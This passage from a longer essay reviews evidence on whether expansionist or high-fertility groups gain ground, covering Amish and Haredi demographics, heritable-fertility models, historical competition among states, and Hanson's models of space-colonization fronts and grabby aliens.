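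### From 400,000 to 300 million

A group of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years passes 300 million, slightly less than the current US population, in about 190 years. The table shows how much longer this would take if fewer children stayed in the group. It assumes 85% stay at first, generations are 25 years apart, and births per woman do not change.

| Children who stay | Doubling time | Years to reach 300 million |
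|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20 years | 191 |
| 75% | 23 years | 223 |
| 65% | 29 years | 277 |
| 50% | 52 years | 493 |
| 36% | No growth | Never |

A modest rise in the share of children who leave therefore delays the result by decades but does not prevent it. Smaller families have a similar effect, because the result depends on how many children stay. If retention fell to 75% and families also became 15% smaller, as Haredi families have since 2003, the group would need about 286 years to reach the same result.

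Larger changes could stop the growth altogether. In Regev and Miletzky's figures, Arab women in Israel averaged 6.2 births in 1973, more than Haredi women at the time, and now average 2.6. A fall of that size would bring the growth in the example to almost exactly zero, even if 85% of children still stayed. A projection based on birth rates in the early 1970s would have wrongly picked Arab Israelis over the Haredim as Israel's fastest-growing group.

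### Inherited fertility in whole populations

Selection could also raise birth rates in the general population, without any strict communities. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, started from the United Nations' population model. In that model, once a country's birth rate has fallen to a low level, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

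change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f).

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the size of the family in which the average child grows up. θ is larger than f because big families supply more of the children. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Most estimates from twin and family studies in modern populations fall between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

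They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, which makes θ exactly one more than f. If women average two children, the average child grows up in a family with three children. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman in each 30-year generation, whatever its current level.

| Projection for 2100 | Without heritability | With heritability |
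|---|---|---|
| Births per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Births per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Births per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Population of Europe | 660 million | 800 million |

In this model, there is less than a 5% chance that world population will stop growing this century. But the result depends on the heritability of fertility, which is uncertain. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would halve the rise per generation. Heritability also changes with circumstances. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling.

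Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured how strongly family size passes from mothers to daughters, whether through genes, upbringing or anything else. He used 82 surveys covering 966,498 women in 40 developing countries, and compared the number of children women had by age 25 with the number their mothers had. Among women born in Bolivia between 1945 and 1954, the two were unrelated. Among those born between 1975 and 1983, each additional sibling was associated with having about one-twelfth of a child more by age 25.

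Vogl attributes much of this change to education. In the older generation, children from large families tended to get more schooling, and educated women then had fewer children. Later, large families became more common among the less educated, whose daughters also had more children. So when birth rates first fell, the families that had been growing fastest were among the first to have fewer children. In countries where women average fewer than three births, Vogl finds that the link between the family sizes of successive generations raises the birth rate by about 4%, or a tenth of a child where the average is 2.5. This effect of selection is small compared with the fall in birth rates that has already occurred in these countries.

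Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that Collins and Page's model makes fertility rise continually once a country has low birth rates. At a rate of 0.3 children per generation, fertility in rich countries should have risen by about half a child over the past 50 years, but it did not. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could hold fertility down. They describe a model by Kolk and colleagues in which people who want large families despite one low-fertility lifestyle gradually take over, unless new lifestyles keep appearing and selection has to start again each time.

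Arenberg and colleagues also show that a population can shrink even if it contains a high-fertility group whose children mostly take after their parents. If nobody joins the group, it grows only when

daughters per woman × fraction who stay > 1.

In Arenberg and colleagues' example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. Four-fifths of the high-fertility group's children stay, and a quarter of the other children join it. The whole population still shrinks by about 1% per generation. The Amish are far from this situation, since Amish women have 2.5 daughters each and 85% stay, which leaves 2.1 daughters per woman in the group. Even a shrinking group can gain population share if everyone else shrinks faster. The result is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of endless population growth than to Kaufmann's claim about shares.

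### Reasons not to project the growth forward

Unlike the Amish, most religious groups do not combine high fertility with high retention. Arenberg and colleagues report that American women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children on average than those born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Kaufmann's book quotes a projection that the Mormon church would grow by at least 30% a decade, but by the church's own count it grew by less than 20% between 2010 and 2020. In a later article, *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*, Kaufmann expected the United States to keep becoming more secular for decades, with the trend levelling off by mid-century.

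Haredi birth rates have fallen too. Regev and Miletzky find that births per woman rose from 4.8 in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 by 2020 and stayed there. The fall was steepest among Sephardic Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. They now average 5.3 births per woman, while Hasidic women still average 7. If these differences persist, selection among the Haredim will favour the Hasidic communities and slow any further decline.

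These recent changes greatly affect forecasts. The official projection had the Haredim reaching 32% of Israel's population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky expect 23% if birth rates stay the same and 18% if Haredi women average five births. Other researchers still expect faster growth. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports an Israel Democracy Institute forecast of almost 25% by 2050, 15 years before Regev and Miletzky's 23%.

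Land and housing also constrain growth. Amish families found new settlements partly to find fertile farmland at reasonable prices, and they started 43 in the past year. A population of 300 million Amish would need over two million congregations at the current average of about 128 people each, compared with 3,285 today. They could hardly all live in rural communities, and nobody knows whether their fertility and retention would stay as high in towns. Haredim are used to living in cities, but housing costs affect them too. Young couples traditionally buy a flat around the time they marry, and rising prices have pushed many towards the edges of the country. The share of Haredi home purchases made in the northern, Haifa and southern districts rose from 18% around 2000 to 44% in 2021–2024.

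The Haredim also depend heavily on the state. Many men study religious texts full-time instead of working, and only 54% have jobs, compared with 87% of other Jewish men. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains why the number of full-time students grew by 83% between 2013 and 2023. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. Regev and Miletzky suggest that cuts in child allowances may have contributed to the fall in births after 2003, along with housing costs and women's careers. Kaufmann had proposed limiting child benefits to the first three children, though he doubted it would have much effect.

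This dependence becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. Tercatin reports that Haredim make up 23.5% of those eligible for military service, a share forecast to reach 40% by 2050, and that national output could be 10% lower if they do not integrate. Other Israelis therefore have more reason to end the exemptions and subsidies as the Haredi population grows. When Cahaner and Malach's figures came out, The Jerusalem Post reported that the government was advancing a law on Haredi conscription and that the exemptions were under legal scrutiny. But growth also gives Haredim more votes to defend the exemptions and subsidies. The combined vote share of the two main Haredi parties rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022.

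### Fertility and retention without resource hunger

These communities grow because they combine high fertility with high retention. The Amish, for example, have large families that live modestly. They buy land to settle their children on, but they limit their consumption and refuse technologies that would make them richer. They are expansionist without being resource-hungry, and their population has grown by 32% since 2017. This is good evidence that values can change the make-up of a population within a few generations, and evidence against the idea that successful groups must be resource-hungry.

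Patience with money does not explain the growth either. Cahaner and Malach find that Haredim spend 58% as much per person as other Jews, partly because they value thrift, but they also save less. About 11% have savings in the capital markets, compared with 28% of other Jews. Their share of wealth may therefore be much smaller than their share of the population. On Cahaner and Malach's figures, they make up about 18% of non-Arab Israelis but receive about 10% of that group's net income.

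Staying in the community is also an imperfect measure of whether values persist, because a community can keep nearly all its children while their preferences gradually change, including how many children they want. Between 2008 and 2024, regular internet use among Haredi adults rose from 28% to 69%, and 81% of Haredi women now have jobs, up from just over half in 2002.

Both communities also live in states that protect them. The Amish do not have to defend their farms against armies, and very few Haredim serve in Israel's army. Their growth shows that modest, fertile groups can become a larger share of the population under that protection, but it tells us little about how they would fare against a rival free to take their land.

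## Whether expansionist states outcompeted restrained ones

### The spread of farming

Most foragers had no state to protect them when farmers wanted their land. Farming feeds more people per hectare than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually outnumbered the foragers they fought. If a valley can support either 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers can be shorter, sicker and worse at fighting and still win. Assadi argues that foragers gradually had to leave, die or take up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake because nobody chose it.

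Ancient DNA suggests that some foragers lost their land to farmers, while others kept it by adopting farming. The first farmers of central Europe descended almost entirely from people who had spread from Anatolia, although they later mixed with local foragers. In Anatolia, early farmers descended mostly from local foragers. Early farmers in Iran and the Levant were genetically distinct from the Anatolian farmers, so farming in the Near East either spread between peoples who stayed where they were or began more than once.

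Where farmers replaced foragers, the foragers' values became less common too. Foragers who copied the farmers may have kept their land and some of their values, as the strategy-stealing assumption would suggest, but they would have had to give up ways of life such as following the herds.

### Simulated empires

In 2013 Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated competition between states in Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Communities on a grid randomly gained and lost traits that help large groups cooperate. States with more of these traits held together better and won more wars, and winners sometimes imposed their traits on the losers. War was most intense near the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare. The model accounted for up to 65% of the variation in where large states existed.

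Bennett (2022) objects in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* that this model started pressure from the steppe everywhere at once in 1500 BCE, produced thousands of tiny states absent from the historical record, and missed a sharp rise in empire size after 600 BCE. In Bennett's own model, a state annexes land when it can bring 20% more warriors there than the current holder. Once the state can no longer expand, its warrior class keeps growing until the state splits in a civil war. Bennett's model accounts for 73% of the variation.

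The farming states in Bennett's model all follow the same rules. They differ in location, luck and military efficiency, which rises when a state faces more efficient enemies. The broad pattern of empires can therefore arise even if no state wants land more than another. But the model cannot show that restraint is safe, because it contains no restrained states.

The largest states in the model did not last correspondingly longer. About 30% of states, including all the largest, collapsed from within, and rivals annexed the rest. States born in a civil war typically lasted about 200 years. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found a similar average, about 220 years, for 41 ancient empires, whose risk of collapse did not seem to depend on age. At that rate, about one empire in eight would last 460 years, the time it takes a growth advantage of one percentage point a year to turn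 an even split into 99 to 1. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) found instead that the risk rises over a state's first two centuries and then levels off.

### Tests on the Seshat databank

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used Seshat, a databank of past societies. Their data covered 373 societies in 35 places between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They used conditions in one century to predict a society's size and complexity in the next, and tried over 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in punishing gods. Only farming and warfare consistently helped, and the spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect. Their equation for scale is

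next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W.

S is the present scale, which combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. Each unit of S means a tenfold increase. A is farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming began. W runs from 0 (neither iron nor cavalry) to 2 (both).

The S² term eventually stops growth. With a yield of one tonne and 4,000 years of farming, scale levels off at about 4.7 without iron and cavalry and 6.1 with them, a roughly 25-fold difference. The historical record looks similar. Very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry, and the biggest stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder. Military competition seems to have enlarged states up to a limit set by technology. If this takes centuries, rapid technological change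 could well hide the effect, as Assadi suggests.

Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. In 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no state of 100,000 square kilometres arose before 1500 CE.

These results provide little evidence about values. Turchin and colleagues measured warfare mainly by the weapons, armour and fortifications that societies used, and a society may adopt armour because it fears its neighbours. They found that military pressure produces large states, but many of those states may have expanded in self-defence.

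### Small and large states in Europe

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that small European states disappeared because only large ones could afford the increasingly expensive armies, cannon and fortresses that war required. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested this on European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres to about 290. Large states were also more likely to disappear than small ones. Abramson attributes this to wealth, since a rich city could hire an army before mass conscription. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% higher than France's.

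*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) matched Abramson's border data to data on 346 wars between states. Territorial concentration, the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state, more than doubled between 1490 and 1790. Small states were more likely to disappear in wartime, and large ones in peacetime, when dynastic unions could end a state without fighting.

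The findings of Abramson and of Cederman and colleagues are compatible. Suppose ten states each hold a tenth of a continent. If one grows to hold half, and the other half splits into ten small states of equal size, the typical state shrinks from 10% to 5% of the continent while concentration rises from 0.10 to 0.275. Concentration is the better measure for the selection thesis, which concerns shares of territory rather than the number of surviving states.

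| Period | Territorial concentration of Europe |
|---|---|
| 1490 | 0.09 |
| 1790 | 0.23 |
| Nineteenth century | Above 0.3 |
| Between the world wars | 0.22 |
| Second World War (peak) | 0.37 |
| Cold War | 0.26 |
| After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up | 0.17 |

The figures after 1790 come from a different historical atlas, but the change of atlas can't explain a reversal this large. Europe is now about as fragmented as it was in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues attribute the reversal to nationalism, which broke up multiethnic empires, and to norms against conquest.

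They also find that states which had gained land through war tended to gain more in later wars. When they compare each country only with its own past, this effect is too small to distinguish from zero, though it remains when they compare pairs of states. Conquest may therefore have made further conquest more likely, or some countries may have had lasting advantages, which could include a taste for expansion. Growth did not always require war. From 1490 to 1790, France gained somewhat more territory peacefully than by fighting.

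### How states die

Fazal's *State Death* examines two centuries of invasions and occupations and finds that a state's fate depended largely on its location. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die. Each rival has reason to fear that the other will take the buffer first, so a buffer state may die whether it is peaceful or warlike.

Violent takeovers of whole states became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths, but notes that they left both countries' borders in place.

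Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disputes the importance of the norm against conquest. His data show that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers thought. Governments now often seize a small area with few people and no garrison, and gamble that the owner will not go to war over it. Altman concludes that the main constraint is on starting wars, and that conquest changed because war declined.

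Either constraint could weaken. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps part of Ukraine. But the war has not yet made expansion look attractive. In *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine*, Cecire (2026) judges Russia's demands structurally unachievable after almost five years of fighting.

### Rome, the Mongols and three societies that held back

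Rome outgrew its neighbours, but Carthage and Macedon also fought wars of conquest, so expansionism alone does not explain Rome's success. Arthur Eckstein's *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006) attributes much of that success to Rome's skill in managing alliances and absorbing outsiders. Defeated Italian communities had to supply soldiers, so each conquest enlarged the army. This helped Rome win its war with Carthage even after losing perhaps 50,000 men in a day at Cannae in 216 BCE.

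There were perhaps a million Mongols, but by 1279 they had conquered Song China, which was far richer and had many times more people. They succeeded through expansion backed by superior cavalry, and through the luck of having a leader, Chinggis Khan, who could unite tribes that usually fought one another. But the empire began to split over the succession in 1260, and the Ming drove the Mongol rulers out of Beijing in 1368. Bennett's model includes similar succession disputes, which break up nomadic confederations every few generations.

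Ming China is a popular but weak example of a rich state that lost by holding back. Zheng He led seven voyages between 1405 and 1433, some as far as East Africa, before the court stopped them. Portugal, with little more than a million people, reached India by sea in 1498 and built an overseas empire. But the Ming dynasty ruled until 1644, when rebels took Beijing and Manchu armies invaded from the north, and more ocean voyages would hardly have prevented either. The Ming were not especially restrained, since they were also trying to annex Vietnam while the voyages were under way. China's size and wealth protected it from Europeans until the nineteenth century, when industrial weapons overcame that defence.

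Japan invaded Korea twice in the 1590s and failed. From the 1630s, its Tokugawa rulers limited foreign trade and banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, and no foreign power invaded for over two centuries. The sea was the main defence, though Japan was also lucky that China's rulers showed little interest in Japan. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, it copied Western industry and armies. By 1910 it had defeated China and Russia and annexed Korea. Japan caught up quickly, as the strategy-stealing assumption would predict, but it gave up its restraint in the process.

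The Māori and the Moriori come closest to a fair comparison because they had the same Polynesian ancestors. The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and their law forbade killing in war. In 1835 about 900 Māori armed with muskets arrived on a European ship. The roughly 1,700 Moriori held a council and decided not to fight. The Māori killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori were left. In 1870 a colonial court awarded the Māori over 97% of the land.

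Distance protected the Moriori for centuries, until invaders had a ship. Their refusal to fight made conquest easier, but warlike values might not have saved them, since even the invaders had left their old lands under pressure from rivals with more muskets.

### Overextension and what empires leave behind

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that great powers often expand until other states unite against them, and keep expanding after it does them more harm than good. He blames domestic politics, in which groups that each want a different war or colony support one another's plans, then tell the public that conquest will bring security. The historian Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), argues that military commitments tend to outgrow the economy that pays for them.

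Expansion also gets harder with distance. In Bennett's model, an army's fighting strength falls almost exponentially as it moves away from its base, because supply officers need supplies too. If one supply officer can support two other people for each 100 kilometres, only about 13% of the army can fight at 500 kilometres, and under 2% at 1,000.

These are good explanations of why no state took over all of Europe, and they fit the finding that empires stop growing at a size that depends on their technology. But they do not show that restrained states outcompete expansionist ones, because a state that expands until it reaches that limit may still end up with more territory than one that never expands.

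An empire's culture can also outlast its rule. The western Roman Empire ended in the fifth century, but hundreds of millions of people speak languages descended from Latin. Most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, which Portugal lost two centuries ago. Hanson counts languages and religions as units of selection too, and by that measure both empires were fairly successful.

It is less clear whether the values of expansionist states did well. Brazilians who speak Portuguese need not share the aims of the kings who colonized Brazil. An empire may also spread beliefs that it did not begin with. Christianity spread for three centuries without an army before Roman emperors adopted it. Conquerors also adopt the culture of the people they conquer, as the Mongol rulers of Persia did when they became Muslims. An expansionist state can thus gain territory while its original values lose influence.

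### Failed conquerors and the number of cases

History books cover Rome in far more detail than aggressive states that failed early, which can make aggression look safer than it was. Suppose a continent has 50 aggressive states and 50 restrained ones, all the same size. After some centuries, only five aggressive states survive, compared with 25 restrained ones, but those five hold 75% of the land, up from the 50% that aggressive states held at the start. Aggression can therefore spread as a policy even if it ruins most states that try it.

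Abramson's data and Cederman and colleagues' tests include states that failed, which reduces this bias. The small number of independent cases is harder to overcome. Mounted warfare began once, north of the Black Sea, and later influenced empires from Rome to China. Many of Seshat's 373 societies ruled the same places one after another. If each side were equally likely to win, expansionists would still win at least seven of ten independent contests 17% of the time.

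The studies also share data. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six of eight quantitative works on social complexity draw on the Seshat database. Bennett tested his model against a map adapted from the 2013 simulation study. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) supports the same general account, but the same team built that simulation. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate researchers using separate data.

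### Whether successful states were patient

Nobody has measured the discount rates of past states, and the indirect evidence is mixed. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden extracted so much from conquered German lands that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. That kind of conquest would have appealed even to an impatient ruler. Prussia looks more patient. Frederick William I built up a large army and treasury but seldom went to war. His saving gained Prussia territory only because his son was willing to risk both in 1740 to seize the rich province of Silesia.

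Patience can also favour restraint. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) models borders as a cartel, in which forward-looking rulers keep taxes high by not competing to govern one another's subjects. For example, respecting a border might bring a ruler 10 units of revenue a year, while poaching a neighbour's subjects might bring 20 this year but start a rivalry that cuts revenue to 9 in every later year. Only a ruler who discounts the future at less than 10% a year will respect the border.

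With different payoffs, a patient ruler is more likely to attack than an impatient one. A war that loses a ruler 20 units now and gains one unit a year forever is worth fighting only if the ruler discounts the future at less than 5% a year.

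## Models of civilizations expanding through space

Settlers in space would have far more unclaimed territory than empires on Earth, which ran into neighbours, coasts and the limits of their supply lines. Each settlement could also equip the next from local material. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of settlers would lead such an expansion after a very long time. His answer depends on the fact that nothing can travel faster than light. Colonists who fall behind the frontier therefore struggle to catch up, and those left behind can do little to restrain those in front.

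### The race at the frontier

In Hanson's model, space is a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed", a craft carrying what is needed to start a colony, lands at an empty oasis and grows on local resources. The colony then launches its own seeds. Many break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors repeat the cycle farther out.

Let x be the distance a seed flies, v its speed and s the number of years a colony grows before it launches. A generation lasts T = s + x/v years, so the frontier advances at an average speed of x/T. If R(s) is the colony's stock of resources at launch, C the cost of a seed, and A(x) the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive, the average number of successors per colony is

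G = R(s) / (C × A(x)).

The colonists who hold the frontier are the ones who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

At the frontier, G, the average number of surviving successors per colony, is exactly 1. If it were 2, some colonies could launch seeds a little sooner or aim them a little farther and still leave enough successors to continue. Those colonies would pull ahead and become the new frontier. So a frontier colony puts nearly all its growth into seeds, even though on average only one of them founds a new colony.

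Suppose seeds fly 100 light years at half the speed of light, and 1% of them fail per light year. A colony's stock grows by 10% a year, and building a seed takes 1,000 times the stock that a colony starts with. About 37% of seeds survive the flight, so a colony must launch 2.7 on average for one to arrive, which takes 2,700 times its starting stock. Growing that much takes 79 years and the flight takes 200, so a generation lasts about 279 years and the frontier moves at 0.36 times the speed of light. The table compares this colony with others that do something besides expand as fast as they can.

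| What each colony does | Years per generation | Loss of speed | Distance behind once the fastest type has gone 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts everything into seeds | 279 | None | None |
| Keeps back 1% of its final stock | 279 | 0.04% | 36 light years |
| Spends half its final stock on other ends | 286 | 2.4% | 2,400 light years |
| Studies each new system for ten years before building | 289 | 3.5% | 3,500 light years |
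| Spends half its income every year | 358 | 22% | 22,000 light years |

A colony that gives away half its final stock needs only seven more years to double it again, a shorter delay than a ten-year search for native life. In this example, the race selects against caution more strongly than against a large one-off gift, and most strongly against steady consumption, which slows growth throughout. Gifts cause longer delays when growth is slower. At 1% a year, replacing half the stock takes 69 years and makes the frontier 6.5% slower.

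The example has to fix the length of the flight because, with steady growth, a longer flight would always be better. Another year of growth at 10% makes up for the losses over ten more light years, which take 20 years to fly. The colony therefore covers the extra ten light years in 21 years, at 0.48 times the speed of light, which is faster than its average. It should keep growing and aim farther until its resources start to run out. With an average speed of 0.36 times the speed of light, waiting longer stops helping once growth has fallen to about 1.3% a year. Hanson proves more generally that if the loss per light year is constant, frontier colonists launch only after local growth has begun to slow. He infers that people with such preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest while its economy was still accelerating.

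Frontier colonists would also give up a great deal for sturdier seeds. Halving the failure rate reduces the number of seeds they need to its square root, for example from a trillion to a million.

### Patient colonists in a hurry

Far from its origin, the expansion may settle into a wave of constant shape. The value of founding a colony then depends on how far behind the front it is, not on the date. Hanson concludes that colonists are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. Their discount rate along the wave is zero, so they care as much about a landing at the front in a million years as about one today.

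Colonists have reason to reach any given star quickly, because the frontier moves on while they wait. Hanson's equations imply that the value of landing there falls with delay at the rate their home colony is growing when it launches them. If the colony is growing 1.3% a year, arriving a year late makes the landing worth about 1.3% less.

Accidents leave some colonies behind the front, where most good oases already have owners. In the model, these stragglers stay longer at each oasis to send more seeds, and each generation falls further back on average. They still want to chase the front because they inherited the preferences of ancestors who won by doing so. They would rather leave than begin a slow project such as enclosing a star to collect its light.

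Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. He suggests that such a wave could have passed through our region long ago, which might explain why the region looks unused. He cites a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. The theory also predicts debris nearby, a shortage of resources that support fast growth, and a distant wall of activity where the front is now.

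Hanson acknowledges that the resources left behind by the first wave of colonists create a difficulty for the model. A slower wave with different preferences could follow and use whatever grew too slowly to interest the first colonists. Volume rises with the cube of distance, so a second wave travelling at 79% of the first one's speed would have reached half as much space. Colonists who never led the expansion might therefore hold much of the territory for a long time.

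### What the model assumes, and who keeps the interior

Like the wider thesis, the race depends on values differing and persisting, and on nothing resetting the process for many generations. Colonies must also be free to act on their values. Nobody can own an empty oasis in advance, so whoever lands first gets it. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which may be reasonable for a very old civilization but not for the first settlers.

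Hanson's 2008 chapter about life a million years from now, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes a period in which governments could still prevent a race to colonize space. While the home system is growing and innovating quickly, it can send later, better-equipped expeditions to overtake anyone who breaks the rules, but it loses this power as its growth slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody behind them can influence them with rewards or threats. A government that wanted a slow or careful expansion would therefore have to control who left and what their descendants could become.

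The chapter also assumes that a developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, so later arrivals could not displace early settlers. Hanson therefore pays more attention to colonists who stay put. A frontier colony might leave behind a few people who develop the oasis and later fill the deserted systems around it, turning a burnt-out region into a crowded one.

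Selection acts only weakly against leaving such people behind. In the example above, a colony that keeps back 1% of its stock loses 36 light years over a distance of about the width of our galaxy. Ordinary accidents could easily mask a handicap that small. Hanson therefore expects the values of the colonists who stay put to be somewhat arbitrary. The race would determine which lineages could leave settlers behind, but it would hardly constrain what those settlers cared about. This matters a great deal for the selection thesis because the interior eventually contains most of the colonized volume.

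Cooperation might also survive. Colonists could form "threads", groups of related colonies stretching back from the front, which keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that did this well would gradually cover more of the front, so values that supported cooperation within a thread could help their holders even though threads competed with one another.

Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that all these assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He presents the analysis as a baseline for comparing other scenarios.

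### Cane toads and beetles

Biologists have observed a similar process, called spatial sorting, in animals. Only the individuals that move farthest reach the edge of a spreading population. They breed with one another there, and their offspring inherit the traits that made them travel far.

Cane toads are the best-known case. Australia imported them in 1935 to control insect pests in Queensland. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the toads spread west across the tropics, the distance they moved each day rose from about 20 metres to 200, and the front sped up from under 15 kilometres a year to more than 50. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that toads bred in a laboratory under the same conditions inherit their parents' rate of dispersal, so the change is at least partly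 genetic.

The toads' habits seem to have changed before their athletic ability did. They first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and only later began to travel farther each night. The first change is more like a change in values than longer legs would be, but it doesn't mean the toads have a goal of spreading across Australia.

The effect depends on the toads having open land to spread into. Shine and colleagues found no such increase in Hawaii, where suitable habitat is patchy and toads had little empty land to invade, or in eastern Australia, where cold nights appear to limit their spread south.

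*Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) describes an experiment in which bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes. In nine populations the beetles bred wherever they ended up. In nine others the researchers shuffled the beetles among the occupied dishes every generation, which kept the number in each dish the same but stopped good travellers from collecting at the edge. After ten generations the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average. Their speeds also varied 41 times as much, and they included the two slowest populations of all.

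Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, ran a similar test with flour beetles. Spatial sorting made the populations spread 6% faster over eight generations. Descendants of beetles from the edge dispersed 92% more than those from the core, but their populations grew 9.9% more slowly than shuffled ones. The slower growth is probably due to "gene surfing", in which harmful genes that happen to be present in a few founders travel with the front.

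These results support Hanson's mechanism but suggest that chance could matter more than his model allows. A frontier colony with one surviving successor is about the smallest possible founding group, so an odd set of values could spread because its holders were at the front early. Exact copying would reduce this risk. Ochocki and Miller point to an experiment with asexual plants in which evolution made populations less variable, and suggest that without sexual mixing the fastest lineage probably takes over. Seeds that copied their designs and goals exactly would resemble those plants more than the beetles.

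*After the games are over* (Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips, 2016) models a fast-moving and a slow-moving type of animal that compete for the same land, both during an invasion and after the front has passed. If moving fast doesn't reduce survival or reproduction, the fast type stays more common than it was at the start, because it occupied the distant land first. If it does reduce them, the slow type soon replaces the fast type everywhere. Such trade-offs are common. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026), a review of invasion fronts, reports that changes that sped up the cane toads also lowered their fertility at the front.

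Expansionist values might fade in settled star systems for the same reason, if people who kept preparing to leave did worse there than people who planned to stay. If defending a star system is as easy as Hanson assumes, any such change would have to begin among the occupants, because slower neighbours could not move in as slow toads move into land that fast ones hold.

### Grabby aliens

The race above is among settlers from a single home world. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models many civilizations that start in different places. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another such civilization displaces it. Quiet civilizations fail to do at least one of these things.

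Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time t rises as t to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would, unless there are fewer than three such steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

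Grabby civilizations would explain why humans appeared early in the universe's history. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, they set a deadline for civilizations like ours, which cannot arise in space that others already control. Anyone who sees an apparently empty sky must have appeared before that deadline.

The model has three parameters.

| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
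| Power n in the timing rule | Dates of major events in Earth's history | 3 to 12, with 6 as a middle value |
| Rate at which grabby civilizations appear | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date for one | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | No alien territory visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The estimate of speed rests on a selection effect. If a civilization started expanding toward us from a billion light years away, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, its territory would be visible from Earth for nine billion years before it arrived if it spread at a tenth of the speed of light, but for only about 110 million years at nine-tenths. So if aliens are common and we see none, they probably expand quickly.

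With these parameter values, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

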